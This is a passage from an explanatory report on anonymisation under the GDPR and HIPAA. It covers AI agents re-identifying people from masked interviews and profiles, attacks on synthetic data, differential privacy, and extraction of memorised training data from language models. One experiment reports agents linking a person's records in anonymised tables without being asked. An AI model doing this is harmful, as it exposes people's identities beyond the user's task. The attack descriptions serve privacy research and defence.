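The researchers also tested the agent on redacted transcripts that the AI company Anthropic had published of interviews in which 125 scientists described how they use AI. Of these scientists, 33 talked about their past research, and the agent proposed names for 11 of them. The researchers had no answer key, but they estimated that nine of the names were correct and rejected the other two because details in the transcripts contradicted them.

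To compare methods on a larger scale, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99% precision, an adaptation of the 2008 Netflix method had a recall of 0.1%. Using a language model to summarise each person's writing, then searching for similar summaries, raised recall to 4.4%. Adding a step in which a model compared the closest candidates and checked whether the best one was the same person raised it to 45.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from comparing and checking candidates, which used to take a human investigator's time.

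A larger pool of candidate accounts protected people less than one might expect. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. The researchers extrapolate to about 45% with a million, though they didn't test a pool that large.

The amount of shared information mattered more. In another experiment, the researchers split each Reddit user's comments into two profiles, one from a general film forum and one from smaller film forums, then tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of the users who had discussed one film in both places and 48% of those who had discussed ten or more.

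All these tests probably overstate how many people an attacker would find in practice. People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and removing the link doesn't make the rest of the account more discreet. Two halves of one person's Reddit history are also more alike than two accounts that the person deliberately keeps apart. Some of the posts may have been in the models' training data, but the models did better with more time to reason, so they were probably not relying only on memorized text. On the other hand, the models in the large matching experiments date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

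In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used the Netflix data to test whether an agent could replace the specialist. They took a few ratings from each of 1,000 randomly chosen subscribers, changed about half of the ratings by one star, and shifted the dates by up to three weeks. Each agent had general instructions and no web access, and had to find the subscriber the ratings came from. With eight ratings, the agents and the classical method all succeeded at least 97% of the time. With only two, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time.

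With two ratings, the classical method reached 56.0% when it allowed dates to differ by 14 days and 60.2% when it allowed 21. The second figure is the fairer comparison because the researchers had shifted dates by up to 21 days. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 reached 53.3%, with large differences between samples. The experiment shows that someone who couldn't have written the 2008 program can now get similar or better results by describing the task in plain language, but not that agents in general beat the classical method. The test was also easier than the original problem, since the pool held 1,000 people instead of half a million and always included the right person.

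Ko and colleagues then studied the search histories that AOL released in 2006. They removed histories in which people had searched for their own names and chose 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. For ten of these, a web-searching agent found a name that the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Because the team picked histories rich in clues, this rate can't be applied to AOL users generally.

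In another experiment, the researchers tested whether agents would identify someone when the user had not asked them to. They gave agents two small invented tables, one of them anonymised, and an ordinary task such as checking whether customers who write reviews also spend more. Exactly one person was in both tables. Claude 4.5 matched that person's two records in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. An instruction to protect privacy reduced these rates to 7% for Claude 4.5 and zero for GPT-5, but the agents also completed slightly fewer of their ordinary tasks. The EDPB warns that people sometimes identify someone by accident, and an institute that analyses coded records with an agent now has to consider that the agent may do so too.

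### When most people have no match

In most of these experiments, every person had a match for the attacker to find, but in other settings most people may have none. Suppose an attacker wants to link 100,000 anonymous accounts to a collection of named profiles, and only 1% of the account holders are in the collection. With a recall of 45%, the attacker correctly names 450 of those 1,000 people. If the attacker also wrongly matches 0.5% of the other 99,000, another 495 people get the wrong name. Precision, the share of matches that are correct, is then 450 out of 945, or about 48%.

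Lermen and colleagues give the general formula. Let *π* be the share of people who have a match, called the base rate, and let *r* be recall. Let *m* be the share of people with a match to whom the attacker gives a wrong name, and *f* the share of people without a match to whom the attacker gives any name at all. Then

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + *πm* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

The example uses *π* = 0.01, *r* = 0.45, *m* = 0 and *f* = 0.005. When *π* is small, precision depends almost entirely on *f*. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the attacker could give at most 50 wrong names, or about one for every 2,000 people without a match.

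Lermen and colleagues applied this formula to their Reddit results and estimated that an attacker could still find at least 9% of the matchable people at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. The evidence for this estimate is weak. To reach that precision, the attacker could make only about one wrong match per million accounts without a match, and the researchers tested only about 5,000 such accounts. If the true error rate were one in 10,000, a test of that size would more likely than not show no errors, even though precision would be only about 8%. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates vary a lot when matches are very rare.

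Low precision also protects people less than it seems to. The attacker in the example has cut 100,000 accounts to 945, and nearly half of those names are right. That may be enough for someone willing to check each one or to send all 945 people a threatening message. The 495 people the attacker names wrongly can also suffer, for example if an employer believes that one of them wrote a post attacking the company.

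### Interviews, letters and writing style

Free text is harder to mask than a table because nobody knows in advance which sentence will identify someone. To test whether masked interviews can be traced back to people, Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, needed interviews whose subjects they already knew. They found 822 people who had invited questions on Reddit and linked to web pages about themselves. A language model used those pages to write a fictional interview with each person about using AI at work, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. They then tested how well 15 combinations of model and settings could identify the people, and the best five each named 47% to 48% of them.

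Those people had put a lot about themselves online, so the figure is a poor guide to the risk for the general population. When Wen and Li attacked all 1,250 real interviews in Anthropic's collection, which covers other workers as well as scientists, they could verify 43 matches, or 3.4%. That may be too low, because it excludes correct guesses they could not verify. The true risk for an ordinary interviewee is probably much closer to 3% than to 48%, but even 3% does not meet the EDPB's standard of insignificant risk.

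Three of the models named 15% to 28% of the invented interviewees without searching the web, relying on what they had learned in training. All three have open weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them privately. An AI company can refuse to let customers unmask people with its own service, but it can't do much about a model running on someone else's computer.

Wen and Li then tested defences on 143 of the interviews, each of which at least one model had already traced to the right person. Common masking software looks for set categories such as names and places, but a job description, a project and a span of years can identify someone without a name. The software lowered the models' average success from 75% to 62%, and for 85% of the interviews at least one model still found the right person.

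Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered the average to 34%, though some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and continued. False details also make the interview less useful to researchers and could lead an attacker to an innocent person.

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, looked for a better compromise. They started with 53 of Anthropic's real interviews that an agent had already traced to a person or a small group, such as the co-authors of a paper. Their method, AURA, uses a web-searching model to find details that could identify the interviewee. Other models rewrite only the risky passages in several ways, and AURA keeps the version that reveals least. The researchers used three different models to try to re-identify the interviewees from the rewritten interviews. They also checked how much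 a reader could still learn by connecting facts about the interviewees with what they had said.

| Method | Interviews still identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking set categories such as names | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite by a language model with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| An earlier method of repeated rewriting | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA, with risky details chosen for each interview | 0–7 | 72–76% |
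| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |
| Random word replacement, loosest setting | 4–10 | 59% |

The ranges show the results for the different attackers and, in AURA's row, for different versions of the method. AURA loses about a quarter of the information to protect most of the interviewees. That loss may be acceptable for a study of attitudes to AI, but it would be a problem for discharge letters if it included the unusual symptoms a researcher wanted to study. Li and colleagues offer no mathematical guarantee, and a stronger model might identify people whom these three attackers missed. They also designed part of AURA's checklist for this collection, so it may not work as well elsewhere.

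Removing facts doesn't help much if the writing style identifies the author. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who had written it, with no web access and no list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. The organisers had never published these reviews, so the model can't have memorised them from the web.

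This works only for people whose writing the model has learned from. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly identified who wrote fewer than 2% of texts when it had reported no knowledge of the writer. Most patients have published little, and a doctor usually writes the discharge letter, so style poses little risk to the people in the hospital's file. It matters more for data that consists of people's own words, such as the comments in the Banco Popular case and the free-text answers in the EDPB's cinema survey. Either could now be traced to a journalist or a prolific blogger, even if the text contains no personal details. Rewriting a text with AI only partly protects its author, as Desai and colleagues found, and deleting old posts doesn't remove them from models already trained on them.

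### What cheaper attacks do to the legal test

European law considers the cost, time and labour needed to identify someone, so unchanged data can become personal when an attack gets easier.

El Emam and colleagues describe the overall chance of re-identification as the chance that someone tries, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Researchers always try, so their experiments measure only the chance of success. Agents make attempts on free text more likely to succeed, but they probably have a larger effect on whether anyone tries, because a jealous partner or a small marketing firm that would never have hired an investigator can afford the few dollars an agent costs.

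In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent answered intrusive questions about consenting volunteers as well as professional investigators did, at one eighteenth of the cost. A Chinese news report on the research, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), gives the agent's cost as $16 and the investigators' as nearly $300. The agent started from people's names, so this wasn't an attack on masked data. But linking masked data to a person requires a named record to match it against, and an agent can now assemble one from scattered public sources.

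Investigating the hospital's 5,000 patients at $300 each would cost $1.5 million. At $1 to $4 each, it would cost $5,000 to $20,000, which an insurer or a blackmailer might well pay. But a low cost per attempt leads to a low cost per correct identification only when a large share of the people in the data can be found. At the same prices, the attacker with 100,000 accounts would spend $100,000 to $400,000 to find 450 people, or about $220 to $890 for each correct name, before any checking to weed out the 495 wrong ones.

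A custodian can therefore no longer call interviews or letters anonymous just because tracing them would take too much work. Old assessments may no longer hold either. On Wen and Li's 143 interviews, a small OpenAI model released in April 2025 identified 42% of the people, and a stronger one from July 2026 identified 95%. Part of that gap is due to the second model being larger, but models are changing fast enough to justify repeating the EDPB's periodic checks every few months for text that is still in use. If a check shows that people can be identified from text already published, it is too late to prevent the exposure.

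Agents also make the distinction between recipients in the Banco Popular judgment less important if all recipients can rent the same agent and search the same web. The distinction still matters when the information needed to identify people is private, as when an insurer holds admission dates next to names.

However cheap agents become, they can't identify a patient from her admission date if no accessible source connects that date with her name. None of the 2026 experiments tested an attack on a hospital table masked to HIPAA's standards, so we don't know whether the old figure of 13 in 100,000 would hold if the attacker used an agent. Removing details and keeping data in a secure environment should still work, because both give the attacker less to match.

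Judges have protected people from easy searches of public information before. Paleka and colleagues cite the 2014 ruling in which the European Court of Justice told Google to delist a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt. The notice was already public, but a search engine made it far easier to combine with other information about him. American courts have a similar idea, practical obscurity, which treats the difficulty of gathering scattered records as a form of privacy.

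As attacks get cheaper, the GDPR's test brings more data under the law, which protects more people and also means more work for researchers who use that data. HIPAA's Safe Harbor adjusts much less, because its list of 18 identifiers stays the same whatever an attack costs. A discharge letter could therefore still count as de-identified in the United States after becoming personal data in Europe.

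## Synthetic data and the influence of one person's record

In the attacks on masked data, every row belonged to someone, and the attacker had to find out who. A synthetic copy contains only invented patients, but each real patient can influence which ones appear, and an attacker who knows how the hospital made the copy can sometimes detect that influence. By contrast, according to Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre argued that synthesis makes attacks "virtually impossible" because no row belongs to a real patient.

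### How real records shape invented ones

The simplest generator counts how often each value occurs in each column of the hospital's file, then draws values for each column separately. The copy has roughly the right number of diabetics and of 80-year-olds, but the link between age and diabetes is mostly lost. A Bayesian network keeps some of these links. It might draw an age, then a diagnosis from those common at that age, then a length of stay from those common for that diagnosis. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two models against each other, one to produce rows and the other to distinguish them from real ones. Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into realistic rows in many small steps.

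Other methods blend similar patients directly. One called SMOTE takes a real record *x*, a similar record *y* and a random number *λ* between 0 and 1, and outputs *x* + *λ*(*y* − *x*). If *x* is a 60-year-old who stayed four days and *y* a 64-year-old who stayed eight, *λ* = 0.5 gives an invented 62-year-old who stayed six, on the straight line between the two real patients. If each line has several invented patients on it, an attacker can draw the lines and look for real patients where they cross. *Neighborhood Watch* (Lautraite, Allard and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack that recovered 85% of the real records this way, on average, with no false ones. The paper extends the attack to Avatar, a commercial method that several hospitals use, and reconstructs a significant part of a breast cancer dataset. The extended attack works when Avatar blends only two neighbours, a setting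 that researchers have used to publish data on patients with multiple sclerosis.

A generator can also reveal that someone's record was in its training data without producing a row that looks like theirs. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Adult, a 1994 US census extract that privacy researchers often use. Only one of the 48,842 people in it has "Holland-Netherlands" listed as their native country. This value appeared in a GAN's synthetic data 92% of the time when the training data included that person's record, and never when it didn't. Anyone who sees the value therefore knows that the person's record was in the training data.

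### Learning about a population or about John Smith

The EDPB deals with such cases under its No Inference criterion. An inference violates this criterion only if it is both specific and meaningful. It is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, rely on the released data, and go beyond what general knowledge or data about the population would reveal.

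For example, someone who reads that green is a popular colour might infer that Connor likes green. That inference is personal data about Connor, but the statement about green is still anonymous because it does not depend on him. The EDPB applies the same reasoning to a bank whose old loan records show that people with certain attributes often fail to repay. If the bank uses this pattern to turn down a new applicant who was never in the records, it has inferred something about her, but the records can still satisfy the criterion.

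If possible, an organisation should trace how someone would reach the inference. If the generator is too opaque for that, the organisation can compare *A(D)* with *A(D′)*, the copies made with and without one person's records. The EDPB calls this person John Smith. Suppose he is the only lighthouse keeper in the hospital's file. If copies made with his record often contain a diabetic lighthouse keeper and copies made without it never do, the copy reveals his diabetes to anyone who knows his job.

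Generators are random, so this comparison needs more than one pair of copies. Even with the Dutch person's record, 8% of the GAN's outputs lacked the telltale value. The hospital would have to make many copies with and without John Smith's record, then do the same for other patients. The EDPB counts an attack only if the attacker can tell when it has succeeded. If someone guesses the salaries of a whole workforce and gets one right, but can't tell which, the criterion is still met.

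### Guessing who was in the data

Membership inference uses the same comparison to test something simpler, whether a given record was in the original data. The result can itself be sensitive. In one of the EDPB's examples, it reveals that Alex belongs to a rowing club. One dataset that Lautraite and colleagues attacked contains only people with HIV, so learning that someone is in it reveals their diagnosis.

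The classic experiment on synthetic tables is by Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*. Their attacker knows the target's record and the generator's training method, and has a separate sample of similar people. The attacker uses this sample to train practice generators, called shadow models, with and without the target. The attacker then trains a classifier to tell the two groups' outputs apart, and applies it to the published copy to guess whether the original data included the target. *Synthetic Data* measures the attacker's advantage, which is the rate of correct "yes" guesses minus the rate of false ones. Privacy gain is 1 minus this advantage, so it is 1 when the copy doesn't help the attacker and 0 when it reveals the target's presence as surely as the original file would.

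The researchers made synthetic copies of 1,000 records at a time from the Adult dataset and from Texas hospital data. For people picked at random, the privacy gain was close to 1. The researchers also picked five unusual patients from the Texas data, such as people with very high bills or exceptionally severe illness. Under the simplest attack, four of the five had an average gain below 0.8 with each of three generators. For one of them, the gain with the GAN was below 0.005.

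The risk extends beyond obvious outliers. Yao and colleagues attacked each of 1,000 records from the Adult dataset in copies made by a Bayesian network. They scored each attack by its AUC, the probability that it rates a copy made with the target record above a copy made without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of the records and at least 0.8 for 54. With hundreds of test copies for each record, chance would hardly ever produce a score of 0.6.

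Methods that blend neighbouring records did worse. Lautraite and colleagues set their attack to wrongly flag 10% of the people who weren't in the data. It then correctly flagged roughly 50% to 70% of those who were, for both SMOTE and Avatar. For a third method, Simulant, it correctly flagged about 20% on the two health datasets. These tests used equal numbers of members and non-members. If only 1% of the people an attacker checks are in the data, 5% to 7% of those flagged using SMOTE or Avatar data would be members. Rare matches lower precision in attacks on masked data for the same reason.

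Attackers may care more about what a record contains than about whether it was used. In *SoK*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) used 14 attacks to infer people's hidden details from a few known ones, on data from 13 methods. They attacked both people in the original data and people held out from it, which is an easy approximation of the EDPB's comparison. Most of the attacks' success carried over to the held-out people, so it came from patterns in the population. The exception among the synthetic methods was one diffusion model, which mainly exposed people with unusual characteristics. Two conventional masking methods, which blank out cells or swap values between rows, were more vulnerable than any generator. A hospital that rejects synthetic data because of these attacks would not necessarily be safer with masking.

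Golob and colleagues also found that membership and reconstruction attacks gave conflicting signals for about a third of the records, so a hospital needs to run both. Less evidence is available for files that spread each patient's data over several linked tables, such as admissions and prescriptions. According to *Finding Connections* (2026), existing attacks do not exploit the links between tables. Few researchers have tried, so the lack of such attacks isn't strong evidence of safety.

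### Why distance scores miss leaks

Many organisations use a quicker check called distance to closest record. They measure how far each synthetic row is from the nearest real row in the training data, then compare these distances with those of real rows held out of training. In the usual version, the synthetic data passes if its closest 5% of rows are no closer to the training data than the closest 5% of held-out rows. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that half of the leading vendors rely entirely on such checks, and that the European Commission used them for synthetic records of cancer patients.

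Yao and colleagues made more than 10,000 synthetic datasets, using nine combinations of a generator and a source. In seven of the nine, every dataset passed, although their attacks revealed clear leaks in most of the combinations. In the other two, the attack worked as well on the datasets that passed as on those that failed. All 20 datasets they made with diffusion models also passed. On most of these, an attacker who saw only synthetic data could identify more than 5% of the members without mistaking any non-member for a member. But the researchers checked only 200 non-members per model, so the attack might make mistakes in a larger group.

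Measuring distance fails in the Dutch example because native country is only one of 15 columns and has little effect on the total. The synthetic rows with the telltale value weren't the closest to the real person's row. Counting exact copies doesn't solve the problem either. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out that a match may be a coincidence, since different people can share the same values, and that a lack of matches doesn't establish privacy.

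Avatar's own metrics have a similar weakness. On the HIV dataset, at Avatar's default setting, the closest invented patient to a real one was someone else's avatar in 87% of cases, which seems reassuring. Linking each avatar to the nearest real patient was correct only 4% of the time. Lautraite and colleagues ran Avatar 200 times to learn where each patient's avatars tend to land, and then linked 29% correctly. Among the 10% of links they were most confident in, 54% were correct. Their attack requires the whole original file, which they admit is hardly realistic, so the result is better evidence of the metric's weakness than of what a real attacker could do.

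People still use distance checks because proper attacks need a lot of computation or data. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) describes a custodian who publishes a new copy of billions of records every week and can't retrain the generator many times before each release. *ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026) mentions a study that needed 75,000 records to test the risk in datasets of 1,000. Its alternative makes two synthetic copies from partly different sets of real records, then tests whether a classifier can tell which set a record came from. This needs only two training runs, and its scores track those of stronger attacks. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) proposes an audit that uses only the published copy, the original records and a held-out sample. These methods are much better than distance checks, but a single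 score for a whole dataset can still hide one badly exposed patient.

### Differential privacy

Every test so far covers only the attacks that someone has tried. *CoRTeC* (2026), which reports four attacks on a new generator, includes the caveat that they bound leakage only as far as they are strong. Differential privacy limits all attacks at once, including those that nobody has invented yet. It applies to the method that produces the data. A randomised method *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's data, and for every set *S* of possible outputs,

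Pr[*M(D)* ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M(D′)* ∈ *S*].

This resembles the EDPB's comparison, but it covers every possible person and dataset. The parameter *ε* (epsilon) sets how much the results may differ. At *ε* = 0 the output can't depend on anybody's data, so it is useless. A larger *ε* allows each person more influence. The GAN in the Dutch example fails at every *ε*, because 92% is more than any multiple of zero. Many methods use a looser version that adds a tiny number *δ* to the right-hand side to allow for rare failures.

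Suppose the hospital wants to publish how many patients have a certain disease. One patient changes the count by at most 1, so the hospital can meet the definition by adding random noise with an average size of 1/*ε*. The published count is then typically off by about 1 at *ε* = 1 and by about 10 at *ε* = 0.1. A private generator adds noise to many such counts, or to its training steps. The privacy losses add up, so two releases at *ε* = 1 together have a guarantee of only *ε* = 2.

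Later processing of the output cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. Let *f* be any such step that doesn't, such as drawing a million more rows from a trained generator or running an attack on them. The result *f(M(D))* falls in a set *T* exactly when *M(D)* falls in the set of outputs that *f* turns into members of *T*. The definition already limits the probability of that set, so the same limit applies to *T*. The hospital could therefore publish a privately trained generator and let people sample from it indefinitely. Retraining the generator on the patients' records would use up more *ε*.

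The proof applies only to software that follows the definition. Stadler and colleagues tested two generators at *ε* = 0.1, where the privacy gain should have been at least 0.89, but it was below 0.1 for two of the five unusual Texas patients. The software had taken each column's range and list of categories from the real data without adding noise, so a patient with the highest bill or a unique category showed up in the copy. The protection mostly returned once the researchers supplied ranges and categories from elsewhere.

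### What a value of epsilon promises

The definition also limits how much an attacker can learn about whether someone is in the data. Suppose the attacker initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the person is, or odds of 1 to 99. If *δ* is 0, seeing the output can multiply those odds by at most *e*^*ε*. At *ε* = 1, they rise to at most 2.72 to 99, a probability of 2.7%. At *ε* = 8, they can reach 2,981 to 99, or about 97%.

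| *ε* | Largest multiple of the odds | Highest suspicion, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 4 | 55 | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

A vendor's promise of "differentially private" data means very little without a stated *ε*. A buyer should also ask whether the guarantee applies to each person or each row. If it applies to each row at *ε* = 1 and a patient has 12 admissions in the file, each on its own row, that patient has a weaker guarantee of *ε* = 12.

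These are limits for the worst case, and real attacks usually achieve much less. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) tested synthetic health data at *ε* = 10 on eight people whom the researchers could link to other records, and the attack had little success. This is weak evidence, because the test covered so few people and the attack relied on distances. Golob and colleagues tested six private generators at values of *ε* from 0.1 to 1,000. Reconstruction became more accurate as *ε* rose to about 10, and then improved by 3.5 percentage points at most. Beyond that point the generators were too simple to reproduce more detail, however little noise they added. So at a high *ε*, patients may be protected because the generator is simple, and a more capable one with the same *ε* could expose them.

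### Singling out and k-anonymity

*k*-anonymity is an older alternative to differential privacy. A table is *k*-anonymous if each combination of identifying details in it, such as age, sex and postcode, appears in at least *k* rows. The hospital could make its table 10-anonymous by widening age bands and postcode areas until every combination matched at least ten patients. The EDPB's predecessor concluded in 2014 that *k*-anonymity removes the risk of singling someone out, whereas differential privacy "may not". *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019; final version 2020) concluded the opposite.

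In their definition, an attacker sees the release and writes a description meant to fit exactly one person in the original data. The attacker can succeed by luck. In a dataset of 365 random Americans, the description "born on March 15th" fits exactly one person with a probability of about 37%. A much more specific description, such as a vegan concert pianist who was born that day and speaks Dutch, would almost never fit anyone by luck. An attacker therefore singles someone out only if they succeed much more often than anyone could with equally specific descriptions written without seeing the release.

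*k*-anonymity fails because an attacker can get most of a description that fits only one person from its groups. Suppose the table shows that exactly ten patients are women aged 50 to 54 from a certain district with a certain rare combination of diagnoses. The attacker adds a condition that about one person in ten meets, such as having a birthday on one of 36 chosen days. The longer description fits exactly one of the ten with a probability of 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Without the table, the attacker would have had almost no chance of singling out a patient with a description this specific. Differential privacy prevents this because a description based on its output can't fit the original data much better than it fits the population.

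The direct harm seems small, because the attack doesn't reveal a name and the attacker can't tell whether it worked. But Cohen and Nissim argue that singling someone out can be a step towards linking them to other records. *k*-anonymity also has a simpler flaw, which Golob and colleagues cite from earlier work. If all ten women in a group have HIV, anyone who knows that a neighbour is among them learns her status.

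Passing the test doesn't make data anonymous either. Cohen and Nissim call it necessary but not sufficient, and prove that exact counts that each pass alone can fail when someone combines enough of them. Their result for differential privacy holds at any fixed *ε*, so it doesn't help anyone choose a value. *Anonymization*, a review of the field, adds that differential privacy is a property of the method, whereas the law treats anonymity as a property of the data, often in a particular context.

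### Accuracy, small groups and harms to everyone

Noise affects small groups most. An error of ten hardly matters if 1,000 of the hospital's patients have diabetes, but it makes the count useless if only three have a rare disease, and those three may be the patients a researcher wanted to study. They are also among the patients a leak would harm most, so the hospital can't fix the problem by exempting them from the noise.

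Stadler and colleagues measured the overall loss by training models to predict the risk of death in the Texas data. With 1,000 records, accuracy was 72.2% for models trained on the real data, 70.5% after conventional masking, 68.0% with an ordinary synthetic copy and 62.0% with a private one at *ε* = 10. With 5,000 records, the private copy reached 68.4%, almost as accurate as the ordinary one. Larger hospitals can therefore get privacy with less loss of accuracy. Some simple statistics were much less accurate. Average accommodation charges were around $10,000 in the real data but more than $200,000 in an ordinary synthetic copy, because the generator had to use ranges taken from elsewhere. Using the real ranges made the averages far more accurate but exposed unusual patients again.

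Stadler and colleagues concluded that synthetic data offers no better trade-off than conventional masking. Scassola and colleagues, who work for Aindo, a company that sells synthetic data, found that recent generators can offer a better one, but they compared the generators with methods that add noise to real rows. The two results are compatible because the masking in Stadler's study also grouped values and deleted rare rows. That masking protected some unusual patients almost completely and left others exposed. A hospital has to compare the methods on its own file.

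Nobody has settled how to choose *ε*, as Ganev and De Cristofaro acknowledge. The GDPR gives no number, and no calculation can determine whether a rise in suspicion from 1% to 2.7% is insignificant, because that depends on whether the data concerns, say, flu jabs or HIV. A hospital could reasonably choose an *ε* of about 1 for a sensitive file that it plans to publish, and accept a higher one for a copy that stays with a research institute. In either case, it should publish the value and, before release, test the synthetic data with attacks that target its most unusual patients' records.

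Even a perfect guarantee permits harm to groups. Suppose the synthetic copy shows that people from one district recover slowly from surgery, and an insurer raises premiums for everyone who lives there. John Smith pays more whether or not his record was in the file, so both differential privacy and the No Inference criterion allow the release. It would be hard to forbid such inferences without forbidding research, since a study linking smoking to cancer reveals something about every smoker. The insurer still processes personal data when it applies the pattern to John Smith, so the GDPR covers that decision even though it doesn't cover the synthetic copy.

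## Whether a trained model contains its training data

Anyone can read the rows of a synthetic copy, but not the weights of a trained model. Yet some models reproduce long passages of their training data word for word when a user types the opening. Regulators and judges disagree about whether the model contains such data. Privacy and copyright law can apply to the training and to the model's output either way, but to the weights only if they contain the data.

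### How weights can hold a passage

A language model works with tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of "The dog barked at the", after which "cat" may be more probable than "moon". The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, or always take the most likely token.

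The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from everything before it. For a passage of *n* tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ after an opening *o*,

Pr[*t*₁ … *t*ₙ | *o*] = Pr[*t*₁ | *o*] × Pr[*t*₂ | *o*, *t*₁] × … × Pr[*t*ₙ | *o*, *t*₁ … *t*ₙ₋₁].

A model contains a passage if its weights make nearly every token almost certain given the ones before it, even though no part of the weights looks like text. If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 50%, the chance of producing the whole passage is about one in a quadrillion. At 90% per token the chance is about 0.5%, and at 99% it is about 61%. Lemley and Cooper show this with Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights Meta has published. After the opening "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", the correct next token has a very high probability at every step, and the model continues with the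 first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

Researchers call this memorisation, and they call recovering the passage from the model extraction. A model may have memorised text that nobody has extracted, so a failed attempt doesn't prove that the text is absent. Memorisation also differs from generalisation. A model that continues "Yours" with "sincerely" has learned a pattern from millions of letters, and would have learned it even if any one of them had been missing. It would almost never produce a page of a novel exactly unless that page had been in its training data. Both examples compare training with and without a particular record, as the EDPB does for inferences about John Smith.

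Models don't have room to memorise everything. In 2022, Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said the company had compressed 2 billion images into its image generator, Stable Diffusion, a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, far too little to keep most of them in recognisable form. But training doesn't divide that space equally. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion on 350,000 of the most duplicated images in its training data, and it produced near-copies of 109. The model therefore contained some of its training images, but it was not an archive of them.

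### How researchers measure extraction

Researchers usually give the model the opening of a passage they believe was in its training data and compare the continuation with the original. Early studies mostly recorded whether a single attempt succeeded. Researchers with access to the token probabilities can instead calculate how likely an attempt is to succeed, which matters because users can try more than once. If a passage has a 1% chance of appearing on each attempt, 69 attempts give an even chance of seeing it at least once, and 300 attempts give about a 95% chance.

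A long exact match is strong evidence of memorisation, because a model is very unlikely to produce 50 tokens of someone else's prose by chance. The evidence can be much weaker when the match is short, because the match may reflect only a general pattern.

These tests also prompt the model with the opening of the text it is meant to reproduce. Anyone can look up the opening of a famous novel, but a neighbour who wants to read a patient's discharge letter probably doesn't have its first 50 tokens. The measured rate can therefore overstate what someone without the opening would learn. It can also understate how much text the weights contain, because a different prompt might have extracted more.

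### Some books almost whole, most hardly at all

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues showed that extraction was a practical concern by recovering 604 passages of training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Of these, 46 contained people's names outside news stories and 32 contained contact details. In later experiments, the same group found that larger models memorise more, that models memorise more of the text that is repeated in their training data, and that prompting a model with a longer opening from a text extracts more of what it memorised. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries, although OpenAI had trained it to behave as an assistant and not simply to continue text.

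These studies show that training data can be extracted from a model, but not how much of any given work the model holds. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured this for 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. The big exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised a few books entirely. From the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it could generate almost the whole book.

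The journalist Timothy B. Lee reported more detailed figures from an early version of the study. Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of exactly reproducing the next 50 tokens for 42% of the same *Harry Potter* book. The share was 4.4% for a similar-sized Llama model released a year and a half earlier. The newer model's share was 0.13% for *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. A claim that the model contained Kadrey's book would therefore have been much weaker than the same claim about *Harry Potter*.

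The model can generate almost a whole book even though only 42% of it passes the 50-token test, because the two results depend on different ways of picking tokens. Suppose each correct token has a probability of 98%. Software that picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities will get 50 in a row right only 36% of the time, so the passage fails the test. Software that always picks the most likely token will get all 50 right every time. A percentage for how much of a book a model has memorised therefore means little unless the researchers also say how they picked tokens and what they counted as success.

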